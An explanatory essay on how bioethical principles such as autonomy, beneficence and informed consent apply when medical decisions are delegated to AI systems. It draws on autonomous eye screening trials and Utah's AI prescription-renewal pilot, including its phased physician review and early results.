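# Bioethics and the delegation of medical decisions to AI

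## How bioethics has governed medical decisions

Bioethics is the field that asks what doctors, nurses, medical researchers and their institutions ought to do, and on what grounds. Its best-known method, principlism, reasons from four principles: respect for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. The method dates from the 1970s, when every medical decision was made by a person, either the clinician, the patient, or a relative or judge acting for the patient. AI systems have now begun to make some decisions that only clinicians used to make, such as renewing a prescription. Bioethicists disagree about whether the four principles can govern those decisions in their current form. Understanding the disagreement requires knowing how people use the principles and what kind of decision-maker the principles assume.

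### Where the four principles came from

In July 1974 the United States set up a national commission to identify the basic ethical principles for research on human beings. The commission deliberated for nearly four years, including an intensive session at the Smithsonian Institution's Belmont Conference Center. On 18 April 1979 the federal health department (now the Department of Health and Human Services, HHS) published *The Belmont Report*. The commissioners had in mind past abuses such as the Tuskegee study, whose investigators followed untreated syphilis in poor, rural Black men and withheld effective treatment long after it became generally available.

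Codes of research ethics already existed, many of them modelled on the Nuremberg code. These codes consisted of rules, and the commission argued that rules often fail in complex situations, conflict with one another and are hard to interpret. It proposed three broader principles that people could use to write and criticise rules: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. It did not claim that these principles would settle every dispute.

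The commission was writing about research, which it defined as activity designed to produce generalizable knowledge. It distinguished this from ordinary practice, which aims only at the good of the individual patient. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress covered both in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which also appeared in 1979. The staff list in the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects' *Belmont Report* names Beauchamp as the commission's philosopher. Their book is now in its eighth edition, and *Principled effects*, a chapter on its influence in ethics and law, describes it as a standard textbook worldwide.

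Beauchamp and Childress had four principles rather than the commission's three because they separated the duty not to harm from beneficence. They argued, as quoted in *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*, that ordinary moral talk distinguishes injuring people from failing to help them, and that the duty not to injure is stricter than the duty to help.

Beauchamp, in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics* (1994), gives a short definition of each:

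- Respect for autonomy is respect for the decision-making capacities of autonomous persons. Patient autonomy, the thing this principle protects in medicine, is a patient's standing and ability to decide about their own care by their own values.
- Non-maleficence is the avoidance of causing harm to others.
- Beneficence covers providing benefits, and also weighing benefits against risks and costs.
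- Justice is the fair distribution of benefits, risks and costs.

Respect for autonomy includes a negative duty not to control the patient's choice, according to the summary of the book in *Empirical investigation of the ethical reasoning of physicians and molecular biologists*. It also includes a positive duty for clinicians to disclose information, make sure the patient has understood it and help the patient decide. The principle of justice does not specify what counts as fair. The Belmont commissioners listed five accepted formulas (an equal share for each, or shares by need, effort, contribution or merit) and did not choose among them.

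Beauchamp draws the principles from the traditions of medicine and from what he calls the common morality, the norms that all reasonable people share. He found non-maleficence and beneficence in the medical traditions, but very little about autonomy. The English physician Thomas Percival, whose 1803 code was the model for the American Medical Association's first, held that patients lose their right to the truth when it might kill them. Autonomy and justice gained their present weight only recently, as patients' rights displaced the idea that doctors should decide according to their own view of the patient's welfare.

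### Specification and balancing

Each of the four principles is binding unless it conflicts with a weightier obligation in a particular case, and none always outranks the others. This idea goes back to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who called such obligations prima facie duties. *Health Care Ethics* (2025), a textbook chapter by Compost Collective, uses chemotherapy as an example. The drugs damage the body, so an absolute ban on harm would forbid them, but the prospect of a cure outweighs the damage.

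Principlists get from principles to a decision by specification and balancing. Specification turns a general principle into a rule precise enough to settle a kind of case. Balancing means judging which principle outweighs another when they conflict in a case. Beauchamp and Childress, in passages that *Compassionate Principlism* quotes, connect specification with policies and balancing with particular judgements. Their example of balancing is a physician who has promised to take her son to the library but has a patient in need. She considers how urgent the library trip is and whether a colleague could step in, and she stays if the patient is likely to die without her. Committees, courts and professional bodies handle specification. They write a rule, test it against their judgements about cases they feel sure of, and revise whichever seems less secure, the rule or a judgement, until they fit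 together. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium.

A case that bioethicists have argued over for decades illustrates both operations. A competent adult is losing a great deal of blood from an ulcer and refuses a transfusion, his best chance of living, because he is a Jehovah's Witness. *Applying the four principles* (Macklin, 2003) sets out the apparent conflict. Respect for the patient favours accepting his refusal. Beneficence seems to favour transfusing him, and so does non-maleficence, because a physician who withholds a proven treatment makes a deliberate decision that will probably lead to harm.

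"Respect autonomy" is too vague to act on here, so it must first be made more specific. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives roughly the rule that bioethics has reached: nobody may carry out a substantial intervention on adults with decision-making capacity without their informed and voluntary consent, even to help them, unless other people are in severe danger. To apply this rule, the physician has to establish whether the man has capacity, understands that he may die, and is speaking freely. Macklin takes the last question seriously, citing anecdotal evidence that some Witnesses firmly refuse blood in front of relatives and a church elder, then accept it when a physician offers to speak with them alone.

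Suppose he passes on all counts. The next step is to balance his probable death against his refusal. Raanan Gillon, the British ethicist whose analysis Macklin is discussing, judges harms by the patient's own values. For a man who believes that a transfusion would deprive him of eternal salvation, losing some years of earthly life is the smaller loss. On this view, beneficence no longer conflicts with autonomy. The cost of treating him without blood is modest, so justice does not count against it either.

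Macklin finds this compelling but shows how much it depends on the facts. She supposes that the patient has four children and a wife with no occupational skills, that the family would have no health insurance once he dies, and that his life insurance would last them a year or two. If harms to the family count, beneficence may oppose the refusal after all. She also imagines Witnesses avoiding doctors altogether because hospitals override refusals, though that harm would come from forcing the transfusion and so seems to favor respecting the refusal. She still sides with the patient, arguing that physicians owe more to their patients than to anyone else their decision affects. Beauchamp (2003), in *Methods and principles in biomedical ethics*, reaches the same conclusion for a different reason. He argues that the man autonomously chose the authority of his church, which gives him a reasonable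 basis for refusing.

New York's Court of Appeals ruled on a real case of this kind in January 1990. Denise Nicoleau, a thirty-five-year-old Jehovah's Witness, had haemorrhaged after giving birth on Long Island, and a lower court had quickly ordered a transfusion without a full hearing. She survived. The Court of Appeals ruled that the hospital should have respected her wishes (Center for Practical Bioethics, *The Case of Jehovah's Witness*).

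People can apply the method and reach a different answer. Macklin concedes that physicians who regard saving life as their primary obligation will almost always put beneficence first, but she replies that the principles were never a deductive system. Some critics regard that latitude as a defect. *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020), for example, argues that nobody can specify or balance the principles without a theory of what is good for people, which principlism lacks.

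### What the rules assume about whoever decides

Three more specific notions carry the principles into daily practice, and each contains a picture of the person making the decision.

Informed consent is permission given voluntarily by a patient who has the capacity to decide and has received and understood the relevant information. According to the encyclopedia entry *Informed Consent*, American courts built the requirement in stages. They recognised the need for consent to treatment in *Schloendorff v. Society of New York Hospital* (1914) and added the physician's duty to inform in *Salgo v. Leland Stanford, Jr. University Board of Trustees* (1957). A clinician who treats without consent may be liable for negligence or battery. A signature is not enough if the patient has not understood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, a physician who discovers that a patient has misunderstood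 a crucial risk should make some effort to explain it again, even if the first explanation was excellent. The requirement therefore assumes a clinician who can take questions and notice confusion.

A fiduciary duty requires someone who holds power over another person's interests to use it for that person's benefit, ahead of their own. Trustees owe this duty to beneficiaries, and lawyers owe it to clients. Doctors are in a similar position because the patient is ill, knows less and cannot easily check the advice. Lawyers disagree, however, about how much of the doctor's duty is enforceable law and how much is professional ethics. The duty assumes that the decision-maker has interests of their own, could be tempted to serve them, and can be held to account for doing so.

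The standard of care is the level of skill and care that a reasonably competent practitioner in the same field would show in the same circumstances. A clinician who falls below it and thereby injures a patient is negligent. Applying the standard requires a body of practitioners with similar training who can testify about what they would have done. The Belmont Report describes two legal standards for disclosure. One is based on what practitioners in the field or locality commonly tell patients, so it depends on the profession, as the standard of care does. The other is based on what a reasonable person would wish to know before deciding.

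All three notions depend on a trained and licensed individual whom a patient can question and a board or court can sanction. Heuser, Steil and Salloch (2025), in *AI Ethics beyond Principles*, draw on the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt to describe the extensive institutional support this involves. Medicine has licensing schemes, professional boards, ethics committees and codes of conduct, along with a long shared history that gives its members a common identity. AI developers belong to no formal profession of that kind, do not share fiduciary duties in the same way, and have less clear legal and professional accountability.

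Principlism makes a similar assumption. Beauchamp wrote in 1994 that using principles well depends on character, moral insight and a sense of personal responsibility, which are qualities of persons that principles cannot supply. He also said that the rules of bioethics include "authority rules", which specify who may make a given decision. In his terms, letting software decide would mean changing an authority rule.

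### Classifiers, language models and agents

How much any of this matters depends on the kind of software. A classifier sorts inputs into categories, for example by taking in a chest X-ray and returning a label or a probability, and someone else must act on the result. A language model produces text in reply to text, so it can ask a patient about symptoms, explain a diagnosis or recommend a drug. Its output may change what people decide, but it does not carry out the decision. An agent can also act. It is typically a language model with access to other software, which lets it open a patient's record, check a drug against the patient's other medicines and send the prescription to a pharmacy. The same model may be used only for advice in one hospital and as an agent in another, depending on what the hospital or vendor permits it to do.

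Much of the ethical writing on medical AI focuses on classifiers and predictive scores. Tan, Modra and Hensman (2025), in *AI ethics for the everyday intensivist*, apply the four principles to intensive care. They open with an ultrasound machine whose built-in AI guides the probe and generates diagnoses. Under beneficence, they discuss a sepsis predictor that hospitals adopted before anyone had thoroughly validated it elsewhere, and which then raised many false alarms. Under justice, they discuss X-ray software that performed poorly on whichever sex was underrepresented in its training data. They insist that physicians stay involved and interpret every output in light of the patient's values. Physicians usually have that role with a classifier, because someone must act on its output before the patient is treated. An agent can carry out the treatment itself unless someone designs it to stop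 and wait for a person.

### What it would mean to "adapt" bioethics

People who say that bioethics must adapt to AI may mean any of three things, which call for different arguments.

The most modest approach is to specify the existing principles for new cases. Beauchamp's example is physicians who also do research, and so owe loyalty to both present and future patients. One rule could forbid them to enrol their own patients. If that is too restrictive, another could allow the dual role if they disclose it and any conflict of interest. The duty to disclose was new, and Beauchamp calls such rules inventions, but the principles behind it stayed the same. A rule that an AI agent may renew a prescription only once the patient knows that no clinician will review the request would also be a specification. Anyone who thinks specification is enough has to produce such rules for the hard cases and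 show that the four principles support them.

Adding a principle is a larger step. The leading candidate is explicability, which combines intelligibility (how a system works) with accountability (who answers for it). Tan and colleagues adopt it as a fifth principle. Other writers, without AI in mind, have proposed dignity, integrity, vulnerability and solidarity. Non-maleficence offers a precedent. Everyone in 1979 agreed that doctors should not harm patients, and the commission had already made this a rule under beneficence. Beauchamp and Childress made it a separate principle because they thought it a distinct duty with its own stringency. This history suggests that a defender of explicability would need a similar argument. If explanations are needed only for safety or consent, the demand for them could remain a rule under the principles that already cover safety and consent.

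Replacing the approach would mean that moral reasoning no longer starts from a set of principles to specify and weigh. In 1994 Beauchamp argued that none of the rival approaches then available displaced principles in the way the historian Thomas Kuhn described one scientific paradigm displacing another. He thought casuistry, for instance, which reasons by analogy from settled cases, was compatible with principles. Some proposals about AI also stop short of replacement. Heuser and colleagues keep the principles and ask developers to attend as well to the practices through which people live with illness and care. Someone who wants replacement has to show that weighing principles is the wrong way to think about delegated decisions, not just that the present list is too short or its rules are out of date.

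## What it means for an AI system to make a medical decision

Delegating a medical decision to an AI system means giving it the authority to settle the decision, rather than asking it for advice. A practical test is what happens if nobody acts after the software produces its output. For example, a hospital's software might recommend a lower dose of a blood thinner. If the patient stays on the old dose until a doctor changes it, the software has given advice, but if the pharmacy dispenses the lower dose unless somebody steps in, the hospital has delegated the decision.

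The same test covers decisions to do nothing. A triage program that moves a patient to the back of the queue has decided that the patient will wait, even though nobody sees anything happen. The test is harder to apply when a sepsis predictor fails to raise an alert. The patient may go untreated, but the nurses still have to watch the patient, so the hospital has not delegated the monitoring. It would have delegated the monitoring if it had cut the nurses' rounds because the predictor was running.

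*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper about AI agents in general, defines delegation more broadly, as also transferring responsibility and accountability. The narrower definition seems better for medicine. A hospital can let software make a decision and remain fully answerable for the result. Who should answer for harm is still in dispute, and a definition that transferred responsibility along with authority would settle that question by wording alone.

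### Advice, habit and chatbots

Decision support is an AI output that a clinician must weigh before deciding. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, an article on European data protection law, gives the example of a program that labels a photographed skin lesion benign or malignant. The clinician looks at both the photograph and the label, then makes the diagnosis. The article contrasts this with partly automated systems, which make decisions themselves but prompt a human for input in certain cases. A hospital that uses such a system has delegated some cases and kept others, so asking whether a product is "autonomous" makes little sense without specifying for which patients.

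Clinicians can also come to rely on a tool so heavily that its output nearly always becomes the decision. A radiologist who has agreed with a program on her last two thousand chest X-rays might start signing its reports after a glance. In practice the program then determines what the reports contain, although nobody has authorised this, she can still reject any report, and her patients believe that she reads the films. Decision support has failed here, and this may be more dangerous than open delegation because the hospital may never have tested the program for use without a human reader. It is a separate question whether she still has meaningful human control, in the sense that the outcome responds to her reasons and she can answer for it.

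A patient who asks a chatbot whether a rash needs a doctor, and stays at home because of the reply, has taken advice without involving a clinician. Neither she nor a hospital gave the chatbot authority over her care, and she could have acted on a magazine article in the same way. The chatbot's reply cannot get her anything the law reserves to clinicians, such as a prescription drug. If a clinic connects the same language model to its prescribing software and lets it issue prescriptions, the clinic has delegated a decision, even if the conversation on the patient's screen looks identical.

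Patients can delegate too. Someone who wears an automated insulin pump has handed over a choice she used to make several times a day.

### Machine autonomy and patient autonomy

Machine autonomy is the extent to which an AI system carries out a task without a human approving each step. It does not imply moral standing. Patient autonomy, which the first of the four principles protects, gives other people a reason not to interfere with a patient's choices, but no one owes that kind of respect to an autonomous pump.

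Giving a machine more autonomy can reduce a patient's autonomy or increase it. Software that changes a patient's treatment without asking her reduces it, but an insulin pump takes over a chore and leaves its wearer freer to plan her day. Doctors have also overridden patients without any machine being involved, as the court found in the case of Denise Nicoleau's transfusion.

Clinicians' autonomy differs from both. *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (2024) argues that doctors' freedom of judgement exists to serve the patient's health and well-being, and deserves protection only as far as it does so better than the alternatives. Patients need no such justification and may decide against good reasons, even arbitrarily. If this argument is right, a machine's accuracy could justify narrowing the doctor's discretion but not the patient's. The article itself concludes that doctors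 still needed their discretion, given the limits of the tools available in 2024.

### Stages and levels

A medical decision has parts, and a hospital can automate some without the others. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into four stages. For a patient with a suspected infection they would look like this:

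- Acquiring information: a monitor records temperature, pulse and blood pressure.
- Analysing it: a program estimates the probability of sepsis.
- Selecting an action: somebody or something chooses an antibiotic and a dose.
- Carrying it out: a pump delivers the drug.

Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. Delegation concerns the selection of an action. A pump that runs at the rate a nurse typed in carries out the nurse's decision, even if no one supervises it. Software that gathers or analyzes information leaves the choice to the clinician, though what it omits may influence that choice. Parasuraman and his co-authors warned that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing them.

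Most medical writers have preferred to rank AI autonomy on a single scale. Danielle Bitterman, Hugo Aerts and Raymond Mak proposed one in 2020, adapted from the levels of automation for self-driving cars. A Harvard summary, *Defining autonomy in medical AI*, describes such a scale as a risk-based model to inform regulation and clinical evaluation. *When Doctors and AI Interact* lists its five levels as data presentation, clinical decision support, conditional automation, high automation and full automation. The clinician makes the decision at the first two levels. Under conditional automation, the system acts while a clinician stands by as backup. Under high automation, it acts without that backup within a defined field or population. Full automation would mean working alone in any medical setting, which Bitterman and her colleagues thought unlikely to be safe in the near term. They ranked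 the levels by who watches for medical events and responds to them, what backup is available, and how specific the field, health system and population are.

Readers cannot tell from a single number which of these three things produced it. On the ladder, a narrow field counts as a lower level of automation, although narrowness and lack of supervision are different properties. A defibrillator implanted in a patient's chest has a very narrow field, yet it works with no human backup at the moment of the shock. Readers also cannot tell from the number what kind of decision the system makes. A system that chose when to switch off ventilators in one hospital's intensive care unit, with no clinician standing by, would have the same level as the defibrillator.

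The word "autonomous" causes similar trouble in billing. Frank, Jarrin and colleagues (2022), in *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines*, explain the assistive, augmentative and autonomous categories that the American Medical Association added to its billing codes. Software counts as autonomous when it draws clinical conclusions without a clinician's concurrent involvement. At the lowest of the category's three levels, the software offers options that a clinician must act on before anything happens. At the middle level, it starts a course of action and alerts someone who can override it. At the highest, a clinician who objects has to intervene on their own initiative. Judged by what happens if nobody acts, the lowest level does not delegate treatment. The middle level generally does, because the course of action continues unless someone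 overrides it.

Newer schemes separate more of this out. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (2026) lists decision authority, oversight and field of operation in separate columns, although it still assigns each combination to one level. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, define autonomy as bounded and task-specific, and assess it alongside safety, workflow and human factors. *When Doctors and AI Interact* raises a deeper objection. It argues that a scale needs a clear notion of machine autonomy if responsibility is supposed to pass from the doctor to the designer as the level rises. The article questions whether medicine has such a notion, since every algorithm depends on the many people who shaped its instructions. This is a fair objection to using levels to assign blame, but it has less force against using them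 to describe who approves what.

### Three devices that already act alone

An implantable defibrillator is a small battery-powered device, usually placed under the skin of the chest, that continuously monitors the heartbeat. If it detects a rhythm that matches criteria a clinician has programmed, it tries to correct the rhythm with rapid pacing or an electric shock. This takes seconds, and the patient may already be unconscious. Patients have carried such devices since 1980. A fast but less dangerous rhythm can mistakenly trigger a painful shock in a patient who is awake. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in Transformed Health Ecosystems* counts autonomous implanted devices among the systems that decide and act with little or no human interaction.

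Closed-loop insulin delivery joins a glucose sensor to a pump. Every few minutes a control algorithm takes the latest reading, predicts where the patient's glucose is heading and raises or lowers the flow of insulin to keep it near a target. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first such system in 2016. Most of these systems are hybrids, in which the patient still has to tell the system about meals. Too much insulin can kill, so designers limit how much the algorithm can deliver and include an alarm for low glucose.

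Autonomous screening for diabetic eye disease is closer to the present dispute, because it replaces a specialist's reading of an image. Diabetes damages the small vessels of the retina, often without symptoms until sight is at risk. When the first such system, IDx-DR, was tested, fewer than half of patients with diabetes in the United States had eye exams as often as recommended. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software reports whether it has detected more than mild disease.

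*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the system at ten primary care sites on people with diabetes and no history of the eye disease. The paper lists the system's maker among its authors' affiliations. Before the trial, the researchers locked the software and set two thresholds it had to beat: 85% sensitivity (the share of patients with the target level of disease whom it detects) and 82.5% specificity (the share of patients without that level of disease whom it clears). Existing clinic staff took the pictures after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, stereoscopic images and retinal scans of the same patients, and a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs.

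Of the 900 people enrolled, 819 had fully analysable results. IDx-DR detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease and correctly gave a negative result to 556 of the 621 who did not. After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%. Another 33 patients, ten of whom had the disease, received no result because the software rejected their images as too poor. In the team's worst-case analysis, which assumed the software was wrong about all 40 patients who lacked a reference grade, sensitivity fell to 80.7%. The FDA authorised the system in 2018, the first in any field of medicine to give a diagnostic result without a clinician also interpreting the image.

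The software's result is final only when it is negative, and even then only for the time being. A patient with a positive result goes on to an eye specialist, who can correct a false alarm. A patient with a negative result goes home, usually for a year, and no specialist looks at the pictures. Delegation would therefore have mattered for the 25 patients whom the software missed in the trial, because they would have gone home without a specialist checking the result.

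IDx-DR is still on the market under the name LumineticsCore, and its maker is now called Digital Diagnostics. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) cites the company's own figure of more than 1,000 clinics. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* lists three systems with FDA clearance in 2026. But according to *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*, fewer than 5% of American patients with diabetes had AI-based screening between 2019 and 2023.

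Performance outside the trial depends heavily on the setting. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, used the software on 875 inpatients at a German diabetes hospital in 2020 and 2021. It returned a grade for only 63.4% of them. The grade matched an ophthalmologist's examination in 54.2% of those cases, overstated the disease in 41.0% and understated it in 4.8%. This was a harder test than the American trial because the team did not dilate pupils or retake rejected images, and it scored four grades of severity instead of a yes or a no. Even so, a clinic that had delegated screening to the software because of the trial's results would have needed another way to screen more than a third of these patients.

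Britain has tested a more cautious arrangement. Retinal Physician describes evaluations in which software reads the images first and human graders review every positive case. People also retrospectively review a proportion of the negatives (a random tenth in one evaluation). False-positive rates for people with no visible disease ranged from 4.3% to 61.4% across eight systems tested on about 200,000 London screening visits.

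### Is delegation nothing new?

These devices support an argument that AI systems raise no new kind of question when they prescribe or diagnose. The argument is that medicine already lets machines make decisions on which lives and eyesight depend, and that bioethics has accommodated them without new principles. The first premise is true, and it refutes the claim that a human must approve every medical decision, since anyone who holds that view must also object to defibrillators.

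The usual reply is that each device has a narrow task, fixed in advance. A cardiologist chooses the patient and programs which rhythms call for a shock, so the defibrillator applies a decision a person has already made, as a nurse follows a standing order. The pump delivers one drug and has one target. The American version of IDx-DR gives one of two findings, or none if the images are poor. Somebody could list each device's possible outputs beforehand and test the device against them.

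This reply explains a lot, but it conflates two meanings of "fixed in advance". IDx-DR's developers trained neural networks to detect lesions instead of writing out a rule for recognising a diseased retina. They then froze the result, which fixed the software's behaviour, and they also fixed the question it answers. A prescribing agent built on a language model can meet both conditions if its operator freezes the model and confines it to a short list of drugs. It is likely to fail them if it accepts whatever a patient types, decides which facts matter and chooses among open-ended responses. No test set covers that range, and an update to the model may change its behaviour.

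A narrow task can still be dangerous or morally difficult, as switching off a ventilator can be. The three devices are therefore a precedent only for decisions that share the features that made delegation acceptable in their case.

### Four features that bear on delegation

Medical decisions differ in how far their effects can be undone. A patient can stop taking a tablet, but an amputation is permanent. Being able to reverse a decision helps little unless someone notices the error in time.

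Urgency is a reason to delegate a decision to AI, because human approval takes time. A person in cardiac arrest may die before a cardiologist can read the trace. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, favour human review wherever the risk is high, but concede that it can delay emergency decisions. They also recommend that a physician review the findings of retinal screening software. Delay would rarely hurt anyone in that case, and the objection to review is that specialists are scarce. Urgency also removes the chance to catch a mistake before it takes effect, so a system that makes urgent decisions needs more testing beforehand.

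Checking whether a decision was correct depends partly on trials, which show how often a system errs across many patients, and partly on feedback about the individual patient. Insulin delivery has both. Eye screening has good trials, but a patient wrongly cleared may not find out until the next examination. Feedback on decisions to stop life support can be misleading, because if a program wrongly predicts that a patient will never recover and the doctors withdraw treatment, the patient dies and the prediction looks right.

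The last feature is how far the right answer depends on the patient's values. Two people with the same tumour and the same odds may reasonably choose differently, one preferring the harsher treatment and the other more good months at home, and no amount of medical data can determine which choice is right for each of them. Sometimes a patient can supply the values in advance, as when she and her clinician agree on a glucose target, which leaves the machine only a technical problem to solve.

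Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task to consider before delegating it, including reversibility, verifiability, subjectivity and criticality, which is the severity of failure. Severity makes each of the four features above matter more, but it does not by itself determine whether a person or a machine should decide, since the defibrillator and the ventilator are both matters of life and death.

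| Decision | Can somebody undo it? | How fast must it come? | Can anyone check it? | Does it depend on the patient's values? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin dose from a closed-loop pump | Partly; sugar or glucagon can counter an excess | Minutes | Yes, from the next glucose readings | Little, once patient and clinician have set the target |
| Shock from an implanted defibrillator | No | Seconds | Yes, afterwards, from the stored heart trace | Little, while the patient wants the device on |
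| Eye screening result that clears a patient | Usually, if another exam comes before sight is lost | Days or weeks | Yes, but only if somebody examines the eyes again | Little |
| Renewal of a long-term prescription | Usually, though some side effects last | Days | Partly, from tests and the patient's own account | Somewhat; the patient may prefer to stop |
| Stopping life support | No | Hours to weeks | Hardly, since death hides a wrong prognosis | Heavily |

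The defibrillator is the easiest case to accept even though a shock can't be undone, because waiting for approval would defeat the device's purpose. Adding up the favourable columns would therefore be a mistake. The defibrillator's place in the table also depends on where one decision ends and another begins. For a patient dying of cancer, repeated shocks may only prolong the suffering, and many such patients ask their doctors to switch the device off. The patient has delegated the technical question of when to shock, but whether to keep receiving shocks is still her decision.

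Decisions about life support are poorly suited to delegation on every criterion. A program might still support the decision by estimating the chance of recovery, and some researchers propose software that predicts what an unconscious patient would have chosen. Both would inform the people deciding, but neither is a reason to let the software decide, since there is usually time for a conversation and nobody could discover an error later.

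Prescription renewal, which AI systems have taken on in pilots in Utah, falls somewhere in between, depending on the drug. Renewal continues an existing treatment, but it includes a judgement that nothing relevant has changed, such as the patient starting a medicine that interacts with the old one, becoming pregnant or developing kidney failure. If a patient has taken a cholesterol tablet for years without trouble, a mistaken renewal will probably do little harm before the next check-up. Lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder, is toxic at doses only slightly above the effective dose, so safe renewal requires a recent blood test.

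## AI prescribing in Utah and the question of a licence

Utah was the first American state to approve a program in which AI renews prescriptions. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 149, which created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to run a regulatory sandbox. In a regulatory sandbox, a government suspends certain rules so that companies can try a product under agreed conditions. A company that wants relief from Utah's rules submits a deployment and safety plan. If the office accepts the plan, it and the company sign a contract listing the rules the state will not enforce.

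In October 2025 the office signed one with Doctronic, a company that runs a free medical chatbot and sells video visits with doctors for $39. The Utah Department of Commerce's press release of 6 January 2026, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, described the software as autonomous and as the first AI to "legally prescribe" routine refills. Journalists repeated the description. For example, TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describes the system as renewing prescriptions "autonomously", although the article also explains that physicians were reviewing every recommendation.

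### What the state agreed to

The contract is public as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which kept its title after the parties signed it. Utah normally allows only licensed practitioners to prescribe. In the contract, the state's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to act against Doctronic when its software authorises a renewal. It also promises not to discipline a clinician whose only role in a renewal is being named as the prescriber. A Doctronic renewal can therefore carry the name of someone who has never dealt with the patient. Federal law still applies, and patients who are harmed can still sue.

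The contract lists 192 drugs. Most treat common long-term conditions, such as high blood pressure, high cholesterol, depression and diabetes, but the list also includes vitamins and a cough medicine. The software may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. It may not start a patient on a drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances such as opioids. The list also excludes injectable drugs and lithium.

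In its May 2026 *Policy Memorandum*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote that the list excludes drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring. That description seems too generous, because the list includes the blood thinner apixaban and the diuretic chlorthalidone, and the office proposes in the same memo that patients taking either drug should have recent laboratory results on file.

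### From request to pharmacy

A patient who wants a renewal first sees a notice that she is dealing with AI, with details of how the company will use her data. She creates an account, and an outside service confirms her identity. She then photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug, the dose and the name, and matches the name to her identity. If it cannot do so, it turns her away and gives her an email address for technical support. Otherwise it checks Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed drugs, for a more recent prescription. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, it sends the case to a Utah physician.

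The software then asks the patient what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether she has noticed side effects. It also asks about her other medicines and supplements, allergies, recent illnesses and any blood tests that were due. It compares her answers with clinical guidelines, then either recommends renewal or refers the case to a physician. She can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system and can send it back to a Doctronic physician. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

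Much of this depends on what the patient knows and remembers to mention. Surescripts can show that a pharmacy dispensed her tablets in March but not that her kidneys have since deteriorated, and it may still list a drug that a hospital told her to stop. In its memo, the office acknowledges these limits and says that a full health record would in principle support a better decision, but it recommended against requiring access to the record for renewal. Doctronic would have to encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video visit, and note why any decline.

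### Three phases, and what the "first 250" counts

The contract sets out three phases of review. In Phase One, a licensed physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In Phase Two, the software sends renewals directly to the pharmacy and physicians review all of them afterwards. In Phase Three, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Phase One is decision support with a human in the loop, because the pharmacy receives nothing unless the physician acts. Delegation would begin with Phase Two, when the patient might take the tablets for several days before a physician looked at her case.

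Accounts of the pilot differ on when Phase One ends. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program*, a law firm's summary, gives the limit as the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, while Drug Topics (2026) gives it as the first 250 requests. Under the contract, however, Phase One covers the first 250 patients and Phase Two the next 1,000, as Healthesystems also reports.

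The contract sorts its drugs into nine classes, so the law firm's version would have physicians review 2,250 prescriptions, including 250 for drugs that prevent blood clots. The actual terms spread 250 patients over 192 drugs, an average of about 1.3 patients per drug if each patient asks for one drug. Physicians might not review any prescriptions for some of the less common drugs before Phase Two.

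Phase One does not end automatically at the 250th patient. State officials wrote in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (April 2026) that Doctronic must first demonstrate consistent safety. The contract names the measures the company must report, such as how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no pass mark.

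In August 2026 physicians were still approving every renewal. "Right now it's still humans in the loop," Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Origo's Hungarian report *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) described the same arrangement in October. The contract was due to end on 24 October 2026 unless the state extended it, which it could do once, for up to a year. Nothing suggests that Doctronic had moved to Phase Two by then, so the planned autonomous renewals had apparently not begun.

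### The five-month results

The state published results from the first five months in May. Doctronic's own physicians assessed the software's decisions, and the sample was small. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9% the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The software escalated the remaining 28% of cases. Physicians thought 69% of these escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

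For 1,000 requests, the percentages work out as follows, if "overly cautious" means that the physician would have renewed the drug:

| | Physician would renew | Physician wanted a closer look | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| Software escalated | 87 | 193 | 280 |
| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

The software and the physicians agreed in 848 cases, or about 85%. Most renewals are routine, so a program that recommended every renewal without asking a question would have agreed with the physicians in 742 cases. The 258 requests that the physicians thought needed a closer look are a better test. The software escalated 193 of them and recommended renewal for the other 65, or about a quarter.

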